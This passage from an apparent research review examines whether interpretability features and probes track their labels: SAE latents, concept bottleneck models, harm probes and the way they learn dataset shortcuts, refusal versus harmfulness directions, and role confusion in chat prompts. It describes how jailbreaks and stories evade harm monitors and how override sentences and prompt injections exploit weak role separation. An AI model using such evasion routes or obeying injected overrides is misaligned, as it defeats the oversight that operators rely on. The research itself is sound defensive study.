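When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with over 80% accuracy on every one. The model therefore had useful features for each task, but a search on SQuAD did not find the right ones for the other datasets. This resembles Waterbirds, where a network contained a usable feature for the bird but its classifier underused it. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

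The researchers also trained ten linear probes on different samples of SQuAD. The probes had very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in whole networks. Changing the wording of the instructions around the SQuAD questions made little difference to the probe or the latents, so a researcher who tested only that kind of change would have thought both were robust.

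A model may also have no single feature for answerability. A question can be unanswerable because a variable is missing, an actor is unknown or the passage is on the wrong subject, and the model may detect each of these in a different way. "Answerable" would then be a useful word for people that covers several of the model's features, and a label based on one dataset would be too broad to hold on the others.

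### Covering a concept and rejecting what lies outside it

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs that fit it and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. The match between them has two parts, recall (the share of the concept's inputs that activate the latent) and precision (the share of inputs activating the latent that fit the concept). The French sentences lowered the living-room latent's recall. A latent with low precision instead activates on inputs its label excludes.

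Zhang and colleagues found many latents of this second kind in a test using 168,964 tokens and 36 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B. For each letter of the alphabet and each autoencoder, they looked for the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The latent matched the letter closely, with a precision of at least 70% as well, in only 5% of the 936 cases.

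In another 55% of cases, the latent fired on nearly all the tokens that start with its letter, typically 97%, but only about a third of the tokens it fired on started with that letter. The latent for *b*, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The extra tokens were especially likely to have the letter in second position. "The letter is near the start" describes these latents better than "starts with this letter", though no short rule that the researchers tried fitted them well.

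The fault lay mostly with the latents, because a linear probe could read the first letter from the model's activations with 96% accuracy. An ordinary check could easily have missed this fault. One written rule for the *b* latent had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.93 on a held-out sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens that did and did not activate the latent, so it included far too few of the tokens on which a broad rule goes wrong.

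A latent can also fail to fire on tokens that fit its label. In one autoencoder, the latent for *s* missed 682 test tokens that begin with *s*. On 306 of them, a latent for the letters *st* fired instead. That latent also fired on "isStatic", which does not begin with *s*, so its range only partly overlaps with that of the *s* latent. This autoencoder keeps only the 40 strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so a latent can be set to zero because others are stronger, which does not show that the model failed to detect the letter.

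Zhang and colleagues also tested an autoencoder on a concept it had never seen. They trained it on an image network's activations for nine of ten kinds of object, leaving out all the pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. A combination of the learned latents still detected tench with a precision of 0.94, but its recall was only 0.61, so it missed 39% of the tench pictures. Features can therefore combine to cover part of a new concept, but high precision does not guarantee that they cover all of it.

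In a separate experiment, the researchers generated artificial activations unlike those of any picture in the dataset. Combinations of latents rejected about 98% of these, though the artificial activations were probably easier to reject than hard negatives. When the researchers gave more weight to rejecting them, the error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 4.1% to 6.6% for one type of autoencoder and from 1.9% to 4.9% for another. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs, recognizing familiar concepts and covering a new concept are thus separate abilities, and a test of one provides little information about the others.

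### Models trained to have named concepts

If names added after training are unreliable, developers could instead train a network to use named concepts from the start. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people have chosen, such as "has a red wing", and then predicts the final label from those scores alone. In principle, anyone can read the scores to see why the model made its prediction.

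A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes models that had to predict the final label from a single concept score. When the researchers trained the concept and label stages together, the model predicted the label better than that concept alone could explain. A score can take any value on a continuous scale, even when the concept is only present or absent, so the network can use the extra values to encode other information.

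Concepts that occur together cause a different problem. If every picture with a cube also contains a sphere, the model can predict "cube" by detecting the sphere, and its predictions will still match the labels. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested this on artificial pictures containing two to four objects of six different shapes. Models were more likely to confuse shapes that were strongly correlated. In the paper's first experiments, weighting the training loss showed promise as a remedy.

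Part of the difficulty is that the labels apply to a whole image and do not mark where the concept is. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) points out that agreement with such labels does not show that the model used the right part of the image. Its method also trains the model with marked regions. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) works on directions fitted to an existing network. It adds a penalty that pushes the directions for correlated concepts towards being perpendicular, which makes it easier to add or remove one concept without changing another.

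Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, worked out when a model must learn the intended concepts. In their main example, a model receives two handwritten digits and must output 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The intended concepts are the digits. Suppose the training pairs are all even–even, odd–odd or odd–even. A model can then reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which are all correct. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is wrong.

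Their theorem assumes that each image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that spreading probability across different concepts does not improve the model's fit. Under these assumptions, the test counts the other combinations of concepts and rule that would fit the training data perfectly. If there are none, any model that fits the data perfectly has learned the intended concepts, though possibly under different names or in a different order. Otherwise, a perfect fit does not show which combination the model has learned.

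The experiments supported this. When the task was to add the two digits, which requires telling all ten digits apart, a concept bottleneck model identified the digits with an F1 score of 0.99 even though nobody had labelled them. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, the same kind of model scored 0.90 for the answer but 0.09 for the digits.

Bortolotti and colleagues also trained models on the three kinds of pair in the example and tested them on even–odd pairs. They varied whether the models received digit labels and whether the second stage was trained separately to produce the answer from the correct digits.

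| Extra training | F1 on familiar kinds of pair | F1 on even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Second stage only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Digit labels only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With every digit labelled, the model could recognize the digits and still combine them by a rule that failed on the missing pairs. Even with both kinds of extra training, the second stage scored only 0.69 on even–odd pairs when given the correct digits directly, and that score varied widely between runs.

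## Features and probes labelled "harm"

Harm detectors learned shortcuts well before anyone probed language models for harm. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues found that a classifier trained to spot toxic comments gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Words for some identities had appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments in its training data. A year later, Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers were more likely to flag tweets in African American English. The people who labelled the training data had shown the same bias, so a test set labelled the same way could not have exposed it.

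A harm probe has an advantage over those classifiers because the language model it reads may already represent harm separately from the cues that accompany it, much as pretrained image networks had features for birds that a new last layer could use. But in many of the datasets used to train probes, the harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections.

### Probes that fail on new collections

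In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same collections, every probe was more than 98% accurate.

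The probes then missed most harmful requests from other datasets. They flagged between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench, two widely used collections. They correctly labelled 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, another everyday collection, as harmless, so they tended to call any unfamiliar prompt harmless. Larger models did not solve the problem. For example, with BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged 13% of HarmBench, compared with 29% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

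Vocabulary alone was nearly enough to pass the ordinary test. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on prompts from the training collections, usually above 95%. This does not prove that the probes relied on vocabulary, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the harmful words in each request but keep the form of the sentence. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the edited prompts.

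The table shows the share of examples that the probes classified correctly after being trained on Alpaca and the harmful dataset named in the second column. The correct label for both edited versions is "harmless".

| Model | Harmful collection | Original | Harmful words replaced | Replaced, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
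| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Across all the collections tested, the probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the prompts with replaced words and flagged the rest as harmful. The probes evidently responded to the requests' phrasing. The training data did little to prevent this, since every prompt phrased like an AdvBench request was harmful and there were no hard negatives.

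The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret. It is consistent with a probe that relies on phrasing, but a probe that classifies most unfamiliar prompts as harmless would also score well. Some of the edited prompts were also odd, because GPT-4o had instructions to use similar-sounding replacements, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

The probes also responded to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, the test suite that includes the question about killing a Python process.

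### How little a high score requires

A probe can pass the ordinary test before the model has done much processing. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first layer of three models, the probes were 94% to 98% accurate on the training collections. Their accuracy on AdvBench was 23% to 33%, compared with 34% to 43% for probes on the last layer. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a toxicity probe's score back through a model and similarly finds that two first-layer features carry most of the signal.

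In a more extreme case, Maruyama and Pace measured harm directions in 39 checkpoints saved during the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Each direction ran from the average activation for Alpaca prompts to the average for harmful ones. The AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training, when the model's weights were still close to random, because even a random network gives different words different activations. When a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, these early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

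By the end of training, the scores on reworded prompts were high again, so the finished model's direction tracked more than shared vocabulary. The discussion site LessWrong automatically rejected the post reporting these results, under its rule against text written with the help of language models. The results deserve little weight until someone replicates them, although the first-layer probes support the same conclusion about vocabulary.

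Wang and colleagues also found evidence that the models could recognize harm. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes had failed on the last two, which suggests that the probes were at fault rather than the models. But this comparison did not include the edited prompts or the safe half of XSTest, so a model that classified prompts by their alarming words could also have done well.

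### A probe that carried over

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got nearly the opposite result. They trained a linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, texts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made harmful prompts harmless by changing the task, for example by asking how many words the text contained.

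The training set had 4,046 prompts. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, including AdvBench and a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The test prompts used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training set and 0.999 on the test set.

Smith and colleagues expected probes built from sparse autoencoder latents to transfer better than the linear probe, reasoning that a few interpretable latents would leave less room for spurious correlations. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes using five or more scored almost perfectly in-distribution but did worse than the linear probe on new data.

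The autoencoder had also lost relevant information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than one trained on the activations themselves, but only about 0.001 lower on the training data. The autoencoder may have failed to learn a concept that the model has. Alternatively, as Smith and colleagues suggest, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may combine many related ones. The probe's direction would then be useful for detecting harm but would not be a unit that the model uses.

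Even an AUROC of 0.999 does not rule out a shortcut. In both the training data and the new data, the jailbreaks accompanied harmful prompts, and the tasks that made a prompt harmless were exercises on its text. A probe could have learned to recognize the general style of a jailbreak or a word exercise. That would not have helped with prompts that had neither, so the result is still good evidence that the probe had learned more than the probes in "False Sense of Security".

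### How thresholds affect the comparison

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, while Smith and colleagues report AUROC. On a collection that contains only harmful prompts, accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe flags. A probe could score every harmful prompt above every harmless one and still flag no harmful prompts, if all the scores on new data fell below the threshold.

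The published accuracies limit how much this could explain. Let r be the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags and f the share of harmless ones. If it flags only the harmful prompt in a pair, it has ranked that pair correctly. If it flags only the harmless one, it has ranked the pair wrongly. The other pairs could go either way, so

r(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − r).

The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 29% of HarmBench and 14% of Dolly, so its AUROC for separating the two datasets could have been anywhere from 0.25 to 0.90. Across all the probes in the experiment, the highest AUROC this calculation allows is about 0.95. Some of the probes may have ranked prompts far better than their accuracies suggest, but no change of threshold could have made any of them as good as Smith and colleagues' probe.

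Two later studies show how much the share of harmful prompts flagged at a fixed threshold can differ from AUROC. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on 16 of 17 datasets at a time and tested them on the one left out. When that was HarmBench, the probe flagged only 43% of the HarmBench prompts at the default threshold. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used a similar procedure with the same model and layer and reported an AUROC of 0.81 for HarmBench.

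### Whether a question signalled harm

Some of the remaining difference may come from punctuation. While checking their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that an autoencoder latent for question marks separated the two classes well. Some of the harmless Alpaca prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. The researchers might have missed this cue without the autoencoder. They removed it and other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, before training the final probes.

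In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the cue was probably reversed, with question form signalling harm. The harmful prompts in ForbiddenQuestions are questions, judging by its name, and BeaverTails is a collection of questions and answers. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, which consists mainly of instructions. Probes that relied on this cue would have classified the instructions in HarmBench and AdvBench as harmless, and they mostly did.

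This explanation is inferred from descriptions of the datasets, and question form cannot have been the only cue. Alpaca contains some questions, which would have weakened the link between question form and harm. Dolly also contains questions, yet the probes flagged only 5% to 21% of its prompts. Rewriting the harmful training prompts as instructions and retraining the probes could test the explanation.

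### More datasets, and cues that remain

More varied training data also helps probes generalise. Fomin's 17 datasets cover ordinary harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails that a model reads while doing a task. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 91% of AdvBench when trained without that dataset. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model, trained with one harmful and one harmless collection, flagged 15% and 42%.

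Training on a variety of datasets did not remove the problem. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the data was split randomly and 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Results on single datasets were also erratic. On one set of prompt injections, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of attacks and the probe for a small Qwen model caught none.

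Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe that recognizes the dataset can infer the label, just as the pneumonia network could infer the label from the hospital. A classifier trained on Llama's activations identified the dataset 89% of the time. But the gap also appeared on datasets that contain both classes, so single-label datasets are not its only cause.

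Fomin then looked for the latents responsible. For a probe built on latents, let w be the weight of one latent after training on all the datasets, and let w₋ᵢ be its weight when dataset i is left out. The latent's retention is

r = the smallest value of w₋ᵢ / w over all the datasets.

A retention near 1 means that the latent is useful whichever datasets are present, while a low or negative retention means that its usefulness depends on one of them. Fomin classed 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights in Llama as shortcuts because their retention was below 0.5. This count depends heavily on the cutoff, since 0.3 would give 7 latents and 0.7 would give 28.

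Removing the 14 latents changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Other latents may carry the same information, just as many separate regions of an X-ray could identify the hospital. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset slightly reduced average accuracy, raising it by 21 points on one dataset and lowering it by 34 on another. Information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with information that helps detect malicious prompts, which makes the shortcut hard to remove after training.

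The prompt can also affect how well a probe transfers. David and Fomin followed the user's message with an instruction to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. In two of three models, this raised the average AUROC on left-out datasets by 3 to 4 percentage points. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, while adding an unrelated sentence helped less or not at all.

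The gain therefore came from asking for a classification, not from mentioning harm. In Gemma, the instruction seems to have aligned the malicious directions for different datasets. David and Fomin do not claim that the improved probe detects harm itself, and a direction shared by many datasets could still represent some other cue that they all contain.

### Prompts that only sound harmful

To control for vocabulary, Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which pairs safe prompts such as the Python question with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" Each test held out a whole group of related prompts, so a probe could not succeed by relying on how a particular word was labelled in training. The probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they used information beyond the words themselves.

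The probes' advantage over the text classifier was less reliable on OR-Bench, a benchmark by other authors that includes toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The text classifier scored 0.64, and the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, depending on the model.

The false-alarm rate of 29% to 42% given earlier was for the hard negatives, while the rate on ordinary Alpaca instructions was at most 3%. At the same default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, so they could partly separate these from the hard negatives. Some of the false alarms may be correct, because OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process and a person might consider some of its "safe" prompts harmful.

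Thresholds carried over to a new dataset worse than rankings did. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The same kind of failure made the HarmBench accuracies in other studies so low.

Training on hard negatives is thus a partial remedy, and how well it works may depend on how closely new hard negatives resemble those in training. Smith and colleagues and Tsatsos both included hard negatives, but their results on new data differed widely. Smith and colleagues had about nine times as many training prompts and used a chat model in its normal chat format. Tsatsos gave plain text to base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

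The choice of a base model probably matters less than it seems. Tsatsos applied the same probes unchanged to chat and reasoning models made from each base model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUROC on OR-Bench ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Wang and colleagues likewise found that probes on base and chat models missed AdvBench requests about equally often. Whatever these probes detect was already present before the models learned to refuse requests.

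### Probes for deployed models

Companies that want to use harm probes have stronger reasons to collect difficult examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included hard negatives chosen by security experts, such as a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. They compared many designs, and their results informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

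The simplest design scores each token with a linear probe and averages the scores. The design selected for further experiments computes weighted averages within short stretches of text, then takes the highest.

| Test prompts | Kind of error | Average of linear scores | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | false alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | false alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% |
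| Short attack requests | missed | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | missed | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attack requests with known jailbreaks | missed | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Attack requests disguised as stories | missed | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The false-alarm rates on harmless security questions are far below the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest. The prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a probe can learn to reject many hard negatives when its training data contains them. The linear probe in this study rejected them nearly as well as the more complex one.

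Averaging over tokens can explain the failure on long prompts without a shortcut. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and a 100-token attack makes up only 0.01% of the average in a prompt of 900,000. The probe could therefore miss the attack even if the model represents it well at those 100 tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe only on short prompts, and it still caught 97% of the attacks in long ones.

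Requests disguised as stories remained difficult for every kind of detector. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% of these prompts when asked to classify them. The researchers suspect that wrong labels cause some of the errors in their results, but they do not consider any of their classifiers secure against determined attackers.

Later work reports better detection with more data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on over a million passages labelled by a language model. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful test passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.

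Researchers still publish harm probes tested only in-distribution. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a separate probe for each of three datasets and tested it on held-out prompts from the same dataset, with F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84%. They conclude that the model's activations already contain information about safety. That may be true, but the first-layer results show that a probe could reach such scores mainly from vocabulary.

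### Harm and refusal

Even a probe that ignores vocabulary and format may detect something other than harm. If a chat model refuses every harmful request in a dataset and answers every harmless one, the labels "harmful" and "about to be refused" apply to the same requests, and a probe can learn either.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the markers that end the user's turn, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

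This gave the researchers two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. They then steered the model by adding a direction v to its activations,

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Adding either direction made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the directions had different roles. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

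A direction labelled "harm" could represent something closer to "I will refuse". Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. Training a model to accept harmful requests also had little effect on that representation. A monitor based on the refusal direction would miss these cases, but one based on the harmfulness direction could still catch them. Their detector, which uses the harmfulness direction, performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model built to detect unsafe requests.

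*HARC* (2026) also finds that harmfulness and refusal are separable, but it reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the model begins to answer. This is compatible with the finding by Zhao and colleagues, who make their claim only about certain jailbreaks. If both findings are true, a harmfulness monitor would work against some attacks and fail against others.

Refusal probably does not explain Smith and colleagues' high score. They labelled a jailbroken request as harmful even if the model complied. Whenever a jailbreak worked, a probe that detected only refusal would have given the request a low score.

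The steering experiment shows that the model relies on the harmfulness direction when it judges a request, but not that the direction tracks harm accurately. If the model judged requests partly by how dangerous they sound, a direction for alarming language would also push its answer towards "Certainly". Ruling that out would require testing whether the direction separates real threats from harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the XSTest questions.

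"Harm" can also refer to what the model writes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identifies a set of weights that models use to produce many kinds of harmful text. Removing these weights sharply reduced harmful answers under four kinds of attack, while removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Recognizing a harmful request, refusing it and writing a harmful answer thus seem to depend on at least partly different mechanisms. A probe may correctly detect a harmful request while the model goes on to help with it, and *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) argues that detecting harmful inputs therefore does not validate a model's behaviour.

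## Features and behaviour labelled "user"

A probe for harm can go wrong by learning trigger words. A probe for "user" has a further problem, because "user" can mean the text in the user section of a prompt, the person typing, or the party whose wishes the system should serve. These coincide in an ordinary chat, where a person types a question into the user section and wants an answer, so a feature that tracks one of them looks like a feature for all three.

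Other uses of a chat model pull them apart:

| Text | In the user section? | Written by the person typing? | Should the model carry out requests in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question typed into a chat | yes | yes | yes |
| An article pasted in for a summary | yes | no | no |
| A sentence typed into a translation service | yes | yes | no |
| The developer's standing instructions | no | no | yes |

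If someone types "Write me a poem" into the translation service, the model should translate the sentence and not write a poem.

### How a prompt marks who is speaking

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. The surrounding software divides this sequence into sections with role tags, which are special tokens that name the speaker. In the format used by Meta's Llama 3 models, a header with the role "system" is followed by the developer's instructions and a token that ends the turn. A second header, with the role "user", introduces the person's message. The last header has the role "assistant", and the model continues from there.

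The tags define the roles, but a section's position and content usually match its role too. The system section comes first and sets a task, while the user section comes later and often contains a question. A model could use these cues instead of the tags to tell the sections apart and still behave correctly in most prompts.

### Shortcuts for telling the sections apart

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied harm probes) tested whether models use the tags. They began with a version of GPT-3.5 they had fine-tuned to prioritise system instructions over user messages. In each prompt, the system section described a service with a restriction, such as a financial assistant that must not recommend specific investments. The user section contained a request for what the restriction prohibited.

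The researchers added an override, a sentence telling the model to ignore the restriction. The model should disregard the override when it appears in the user section, but not when it appears in the system section, where it has the developer's authority.

| Model | Refusals with the override in the user section | Refusals with the override in the system section |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
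| After fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The original model's answers depended partly on where the override came from. The fine-tuned model's answers hardly did, apparently because it had learned to refuse whenever such a sentence appeared. Refusals in the last column are not clearly mistakes, because the system section contradicts itself there, but the almost equal rates show that fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to role. Both models would have scored nearly perfectly on a test with the override only in the user section.

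To find out which cues a model uses, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples. The system section set a task, and the user section contained text that could be either material for the task or a separate request. In one example, the task was to classify a question as calling for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, the user section read "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct response was "Hypothetical". The researchers then tested the model on four sets of prompts quite different from the training examples, in which the user section contained instructions that the model should treat as data.

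The trained model did much better than the original, but it still carried out some instructions in the user section, such as a request to check a sentence's grammar. Similar tasks had appeared in the system sections of the training data. The researchers therefore suspected that the model was identifying the system section by the type of task, so they swapped the contents of the two sections in their validation examples. The model mostly gave the same answers as before, whereas a model that used the tags would have changed its answers to fit the new system section.

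They then added swapped examples to the training data, so that the type of task no longer indicated the role. The table shows how often Llama responded correctly on each test set. The last column gives results for a different remedy, described below.

| Test set | Before training | First training set | Swapped examples added | First training set with a position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
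| B | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| C | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| D | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The swapped examples helped most on sets C and D. But the key instruction came at the very start of the system section in both the training and test prompts, so the model could also have been using how close the instruction was to the start of the text.

Wang and colleagues tested this by putting general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the key instruction. Performance fell sharply, but it fell much less when the same sentences came after the instruction. In a simpler task with a yes-or-no answer, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%.

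The extra sentences changed the prompt's content as well as the instruction's position. The researchers therefore tried inserting blank tokens instead, and in another test they changed only the position numbers that mark each token's place. In both tests, the further the key instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. The model seems to have given special authority to whatever came first and treated everything after it, from either section, about equally.

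### A gap in the position numbers

Training examples with general sentences before the key instruction reduced the second shortcut, just as swapped examples had reduced the first. But both fixes required someone to find the cue first. Wang and colleagues suspect that models rely on such cues because the role tags are a weak signal. Pretraining text contains few role tags, whereas models are already good at marking the first tokens of a text. In the terms Hermann and colleagues used for image networks, the tags are perfectly predictive but less available than the shortcut cues.

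The researchers therefore tried to make the difference between the sections easier to detect. If the last system token has position number k, the first user token normally has k + 1. They changed it to

k + 1 + d,

with d set to 256 or 512, and kept the order of tokens within each section. They then trained the model with these numbers.

With the first training set, the gap raised Llama's score on set C from 33% to 62%, but raised its score on set D only from 33% to 37%. The score of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it rose from 70% to 92% on set C and from 37% to 50% on set D. Training Llama's internal representation of the tags changed its scores by at most three points.

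On sets C and D, the swapped examples helped Llama far more than the gap did, but researchers can use the gap without knowing about the task-type cue. When they combined the gap with the swapped examples, it also reduced the effect of distance from the start more than the training examples with extra sentences did. With the gap, Llama's accuracy on ordinary prompts was only slightly lower, at 96% to 97% compared with 98% after standard training.

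The gap gives a model another cue to the role but does not teach it to use the tags. The cue works because the operator can make it match the role in every prompt. That may be enough for a deployed system, but good performance with the gap is weak evidence that the model has a general concept of "user".

Most of these results are behavioural, showing which changes to a prompt alter the model's answers. Wang and colleagues did not look for an internal feature labelled "user". If a model's answers stay the same when a role changes, the model may not represent the role, or it may represent the role without relying on it.

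### Role probes

A probe can test whether the role is readable from the activations, but ordinary conversations make poor training data. User sections contain questions and requests, and assistant sections contain explanations, so a probe could score well by recognizing the style. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoid this by taking passages of ordinary web text and placing each one under every tag in turn. The probe estimates the probability of each role r from a token's activations h:

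P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s),

where the sum runs over all the roles. Because every passage appears equally often under every tag, its wording carries no information about the right answer. The probe has to use whatever difference the tag makes to the activations.

Ye and colleagues applied probes of this kind to conversations and found that models tend to represent text that reads like a given role as belonging to that role, regardless of its tag. Careful training data can therefore make the probe's labels independent of style, but the feature that the probe finds still depends on it. "Sounds like a user" might describe such a feature better than "is in the user section".

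Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared a role probe with four other internal signals for detecting outside material that contained its own instructions. They used two recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They compared prompts containing such material with 1,000 harmless prompts in exactly the same template, because a different layout would have changed the activations and given the detectors an easy cue.

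Against these matched controls, the role probe had an AUROC of 0.707 on Qwen and 0.770 on Gemma. Three of the five signals, including the role probe, detected the embedded instructions better when the model went on to follow them, while the other two detected them better when it did not. So signals that share a purpose can track different things, such as the presence of an instruction or its influence on the response. The comparison provides little evidence about "user" in particular, because the role score measured how much the outside material resembled system text.

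### Features that depend on the speaker

A feature can also follow whoever is speaking rather than a fixed role. *Slot Machines* (2026) examines how language models keep track of several entities in a conversation, using separate parts of the activations called slots. One slot held the entities that the current speaker had mentioned earlier, so it represented the user's entities during a user turn and the assistant's during an assistant turn. The study found no fixed "user slot" that worked in both kinds of turn.

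Someone who looked only at user turns could reasonably have labelled this slot "mentioned by the user", but the label would fail on assistant turns. Similarly, a BERT neuron seemed to mean different things in different collections of sentences. Emotion labels can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic (2026) found that emotion features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, so an anger feature can be active while the model reads a user's message even if the user is not angry.

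The model's predictions about the user can even reflect the assistant. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models an unfinished message in which the user says a coin flip will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one. The message stops just before the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability once the order of the tasks and any general preference for "heads" are averaged out.

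Models that had only been through pretraining mostly did. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless outcome an average probability of about 83%, and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B gave it 54%. Further training on harmful advice reversed the preference in two of three versions of the Llama model, although this training applied only to the assistant's turns and the user messages were ordinary requests. The size of the bias also tended to follow the model's stated preferences between the tasks.

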